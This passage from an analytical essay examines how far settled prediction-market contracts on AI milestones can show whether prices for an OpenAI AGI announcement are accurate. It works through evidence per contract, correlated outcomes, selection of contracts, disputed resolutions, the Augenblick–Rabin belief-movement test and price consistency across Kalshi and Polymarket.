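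The finding weakens one argument for trusting AGI prices. Traders who win short-term contracts have more money to bet with afterwards, so they have more influence in a market than they would in a simple poll. That improves the price of a distant contract only if winners see the distant future differently from losers. If traders' views on AGI dates are as unrelated to their accuracy on short-term questions as the tournament participants' views on risk were, the winners' extra influence would barely change the AGI price.

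Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to distant risks. Forecasters get feedback too slowly to learn from it, and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term outcome. AGI contracts have both problems. A trader who bought Kalshi's 2029 contract in 2026 may learn nothing definite for years. A benchmark contract settles sooner, but the benchmark's connection to AGI is disputed. However, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock were arguing about how people learn, and did not measure how quickly accuracy declines as dates get more distant.

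A more direct test is due in 2030. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, both far below the 44% chance Kalshi's traders gave that OpenAI would announce AGI by about the same date. Bostrom and OpenAI could easily disagree, so the tournament's answer won't settle Kalshi's contract. If Bostrom says yes, the result will strongly favour the experts, who gave that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, it will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%.

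## How much a small, correlated record can show

People who trust market prices, people who would buy AGI contracts and people who would sell them all cite the same few dozen settled contracts on AI milestones, but they expect different frequencies of Yes resolutions. If prices are sound, 13% of contracts that trade at 13 cents, as the ones on an AGI announcement in 2026 did, should resolve Yes. A buyer might expect 25%, and a seller 5%. Someone who thinks the record is hardly relevant to AGI predicts no frequency, so no number of settled benchmark contracts can prove them wrong. Settled contracts can distinguish between the other three views only if there are enough of them and they don't all depend on the same events.

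### How many contracts it takes

Suppose a venue prices a group of contracts at 30 cents, and a critic claims that half of them will resolve Yes. Each Yes is 0.5/0.3 times as likely if the critic is right, so it multiplies the odds in the critic's favour by 1.67. Each No multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If we take the natural logarithm of each factor, the evidence from independent contracts simply adds up, in units called nats. When the critic is right, the average evidence per contract is

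0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087 nats

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires ln(20), or about 3.0 nats, of evidence, which 34 contracts would provide on average. With 34 contracts, the odds would fall short of 20 to 1 by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1 would require about 68 contracts.

The same calculation for other errors shows how quickly the requirement grows as the error shrinks:

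| Price | True frequency of Yes | Evidence per contract (nats) | Independent contracts for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.087 | 34 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.023 | 133 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.006 | 518 |
| 13% | 25% | 0.052 | 57 |
| 13% | 5% | 0.036 | 84 |

The last two rows describe the buyer and the seller of the AGI contract. Each would need dozens of independent contracts at about that price to convince someone who trusts the price that it is wrong.

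One settled contract is weak evidence of how well a market forecasts. If Manifold's olympiad price was 26% just before the result, the Yes outcome favours a rival forecast of 50% by 0.5/0.26, or 1.9 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally would now give the rival about a 66% chance of being the better forecaster. If the price was 40%, as another trader remembered, the ratio is only 1.25 to 1. At January's price of 85%, the same outcome favours the market by 1.7 to 1.

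### Contracts that move together

Counting contracts separately overstates the evidence when several depend on the same result. Six of the prices for 2025 benchmark thresholds date from mid-2025 or earlier, and five of those six events didn't happen. We can compare the view that the six prices were right with the view that they were all too high by an intercept of −1, which turns a price of 50 cents into a 27% chance. If the contracts were independent, the outcomes would favour the second view by 5.0 to 1.

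But four of the six are thresholds on the same test, Humanity's Last Exam, so a single score settled all four. That score fell between 25% and 40%, which had a 36% chance according to the market prices and a 50% chance according to the corrected prices. Counting the four as one result lowers the odds to 2.9 to 1. Even those odds overstate the evidence, because the same companies' models took all three tests.

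In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which could spend longer on harder problems. Other companies soon followed, and scores in mathematics, coding and abstract puzzles rose together over the next year. A trader who hadn't foreseen that one advance would have been wrong about many contracts at once, because it affected all their outcomes.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the damage:

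effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of contracts and r is the average correlation between their errors (the gaps between outcome and price). If two contracts are each priced at 30 cents and r is 0.3, learning that one resolved Yes raises the chance that the other will too from 30% to 51%. Forty such contracts carry about as much information as three independent ones, because 40/12.7 is 3.1. In the critic's case, they would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.3 on average, compared with 33 if they were independent.

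Adding contracts of the same kind barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between contracts. If r were 0.3, an illustrative value, not a measured one, the limit would be 3.3 independent contracts. An unlimited number of contracts would be worth 34 independent ones only if r were below 0.03. Even with an r of 0.01, the 4,215 markets in Manifold's "ai" category would count as about 98 independent markets.

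Spreading contracts over time is a better remedy for correlated errors. If prices are sound, the errors of two contracts are uncorrelated when the second opens after the first has settled, because traders in the second already know how the first turned out. Ten contracts from ten successive years could therefore show more than forty from 2025, the year in which most of the AI thresholds with surviving prices had their deadlines.

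### Which contracts enter the record

Any Manifold user can write a question, while Kalshi and Polymarket decide what to list and earn nothing from contracts that nobody trades. Dramatic thresholds attract bets even when they are far out of reach, as 90% on FrontierMath was in 2025. Choosing such questions doesn't make accurate prices look wrong, because if traders correctly price a set of long shots at 2 cents, about 2% of them will resolve Yes regardless of who picked them. But a record full of long shots provides little evidence about whether the prices were accurate. It would take about 960 independent contracts at 2 cents to get 20-to-1 odds that the right price was 1 cent instead of 2.

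Selecting contracts distorts the record more when the selection depends on what happened later. People have more reason to recall and repeat the 26% price on the olympiad than a 26% price on a contract that expired worthless. Selecting contracts by total trading volume has a similar effect, because traders often put money in after news, as they did with Polymarket's contract on driverless Tesla taxis after Musk commented on its odds.

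Ambiguous cases can distort the record even if they are rare. Suppose traders correctly price 100 contracts at 30 cents. In 70 cases nothing happens, in 20 the event clearly happens, and in 10 something happens that arguably counts and the venue rules Yes. A researcher who drops the disputed cases will find 20 Yes outcomes among 90 contracts, or 22%, and conclude that traders overestimated the chance of Yes. The error tends to be in this direction because people rarely dispute a contract when nothing has happened.

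Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts lead to a vote by holders of the UMA token, according to a company spokeswoman quoted in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint. That figure is an average across the whole site, where most contracts have an obvious outcome, such as a final score. The Journal also found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. Keeping disputed cases in the sample therefore also has a drawback, because people with a stake voted on some of the outcomes.

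a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a dispute that closely resembles the one an AGI announcement could cause. More than $6 million went into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders argued over whether "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting" should decide. Polymarket's AGI contract names the same two kinds of source. A study that excluded such disputes would have no evidence on how well traders predict rulings, which may be the skill that a holder of AGI shares needs most.

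### A test that needs no outcome

It is possible to learn something about a price before its contract settles. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that someone who updates rationally can't keep changing their mind by large amounts without, on average, becoming more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by p × (1 − p). For a contract that eventually settles, uncertainty ends at zero, so

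expected total movement = starting price × (1 − starting price)

In the 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

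A contract that starts at 13% has a budget of 0.113. One swing from 10% to 33% and back uses 0.106, nearly all of it. But the budget is an average, so a rational price will sometimes exceed it. The simplest version of the test rejects rationality with 95% confidence only if a contract's movement is more than 20 times its budget. For this contract, that means movement above 2.26, or more than 21 such swings. Augenblick and Rabin tighten the limit. For a forecast that starts at 50%, a better proof lowers it from 5 to 2.07, and their simulations suggest that about 1.31 would be enough.

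Large swings allow a more direct calculation. A rational price of 10 cents can reach 33 cents at most 30% of the time, since otherwise buying at 10 and selling at 33 would be profitable on average. If the price moves in small steps, it then has a 74% chance of returning to 10 before it reaches a dollar. One full swing, up to 33 and back to 10, therefore has a probability of about 23%, and two have a probability of about 5%. This calculation is valid only if the two levels are fixed before anyone looks at the chart.

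Polymarket's AGI contract for 2026 has moved much less than that in the surviving prices. The Information reported a range of 11% to 15% for Kalshi and Polymarket in late 2025. A tracking page for the Polymarket contract shows 14 cents on 18 May 2026, up 1.5 cents in a week, and the price was 12 cents on 3 June. If the contract started at 13 cents, the recorded changes add up to 0.0007 of movement, while uncertainty fell by 0.0075. The recorded movement looks too small, but a single unrecorded swing of six points and back during the winter would make up the difference.

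The starting price matters just as much. If it is 15 cents, uncertainty has fallen by 0.022. If it is 11 cents, uncertainty has risen slightly, which would make even these small changes look excessive. None of these figures is near the limit of 2.26. Augenblick and Rabin explain that a single contract can never fail the test for moving too little, because there may happen to be almost no news to move a rational price. The readings also end before Brockman's remark in September, which was probably the best occasion for a large move.

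Using every trade instead of occasional readings would make the result worse. Buyers usually pay slightly more than sellers receive, so the recorded price bounces even when nobody has changed their mind. By mid-June, Struct had counted 3,371 transactions, averaging about $23, by 504 traders. If each transaction had moved the price by one cent, the bouncing alone would have added 0.34, three times the budget. The largest of the 25 latest trades listed was $104, and two accounts made 14 of the 25.

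Very small trades can give misleading prices, as trades from mid-May show. Over three days, Yes shares in the Polymarket contract traded at between 10.6 and 15 cents. The 15-cent price came from sales of $1.50 and $2.90. A day later, one trader bought about $1,860 of No at 88 cents, equivalent to 12 cents for Yes, then another $909 at the same price. Those larger purchases are better evidence of what someone with substantial money at stake believed. Counting the fall from 15 to 12 cents as a change of opinion would add 0.0009 to the measured movement, more than all the movement in the dated readings. A fair test would use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, recorded at fixed times, such as once a week.

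Manifold's olympiad market moved far more. Its best-known prices went from 40% in early 2022 to 85%, 50%, 26% and 93% before it resolved Yes, which gives a movement of about 0.84 against a budget of 0.24. That is reason to suspect that traders moved the price too much, but not enough to prove it, especially since choosing the peaks and troughs afterwards inflates the total.

Large groups of forecasts give clearer results. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also studied sports prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, and found about the right amount of movement after removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So a heavily traded market can correct individuals' tendency to change their minds too much, but the AGI contract is thinly traded.

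Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An executive's interview or another benchmark record is weak evidence about whether OpenAI will announce AGI by December, so this kind of news may make excess movement in AGI prices more likely.

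To test AGI prices as a group, we would need many more contracts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging over contracts only if their total movement is at least 3, and we would expect to need about 27 contracts starting at 13 cents to reach that total. People who think prices lag behind progress claim that AGI prices drift in a predictable direction, but the movement test mainly detects prices that keep returning towards 50%. Other tests are better at finding drift.

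### Consistency across deadlines and venues

When prices contradict each other, we also know before the outcome that at least one is wrong. This happened on Manifold with ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, where markets on the same score differed by 9 and 18 points. The three Kalshi prices that Solflare lists for an AGI announcement are consistent in the most basic way, since a later deadline is never priced as less likely than an earlier one. But this is little evidence that they are accurate, because the prices would still rise with the deadline if traders had doubled or halved all three.

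The two real-money venues can be compared because almost any announcement that satisfies Kalshi's rule would also satisfy Polymarket's broader one. A Yes contract should therefore cost at least as much on Polymarket. Polymarket's price was lower, at 12.5 cents on 11 May against Kalshi's 15 cents in early April, but most of that gap could come from the difference in dates. At a constant monthly chance, 15% in early April would have fallen to about 13% by 11 May. The remaining half-point is too small to mean anything.

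Even if both prices had been available on the same day, few traders would have bothered to close the gap. Buying Yes on Polymarket at 12.5 cents and No on Kalshi at 85 cents would cost 97.5 cents for an almost certain dollar. Kalshi's fee would take about 0.9 cents if it is proportional to p × (1 − p), leaving a profit of 1.6 cents after a wait of more than seven months. Prices on the two venues can therefore differ by two or three points without either group having made a mistake worth correcting.

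Kalshi's April prices implied a 15% chance for 2026 and 13% for 2027 and for each of the two years after. But the 15% covered only the nine months left in 2026, which is equivalent to about 20% for a full year. Traders may have expected something particular to happen in 2026, or they may have overpaid for the nearest deadline. If OpenAI announces nothing by the end of December, April's prices imply that the 2027 contract should start January at about 13 cents. A price closer to 20 cents without major news would suggest that traders overpay for whichever deadline comes next.
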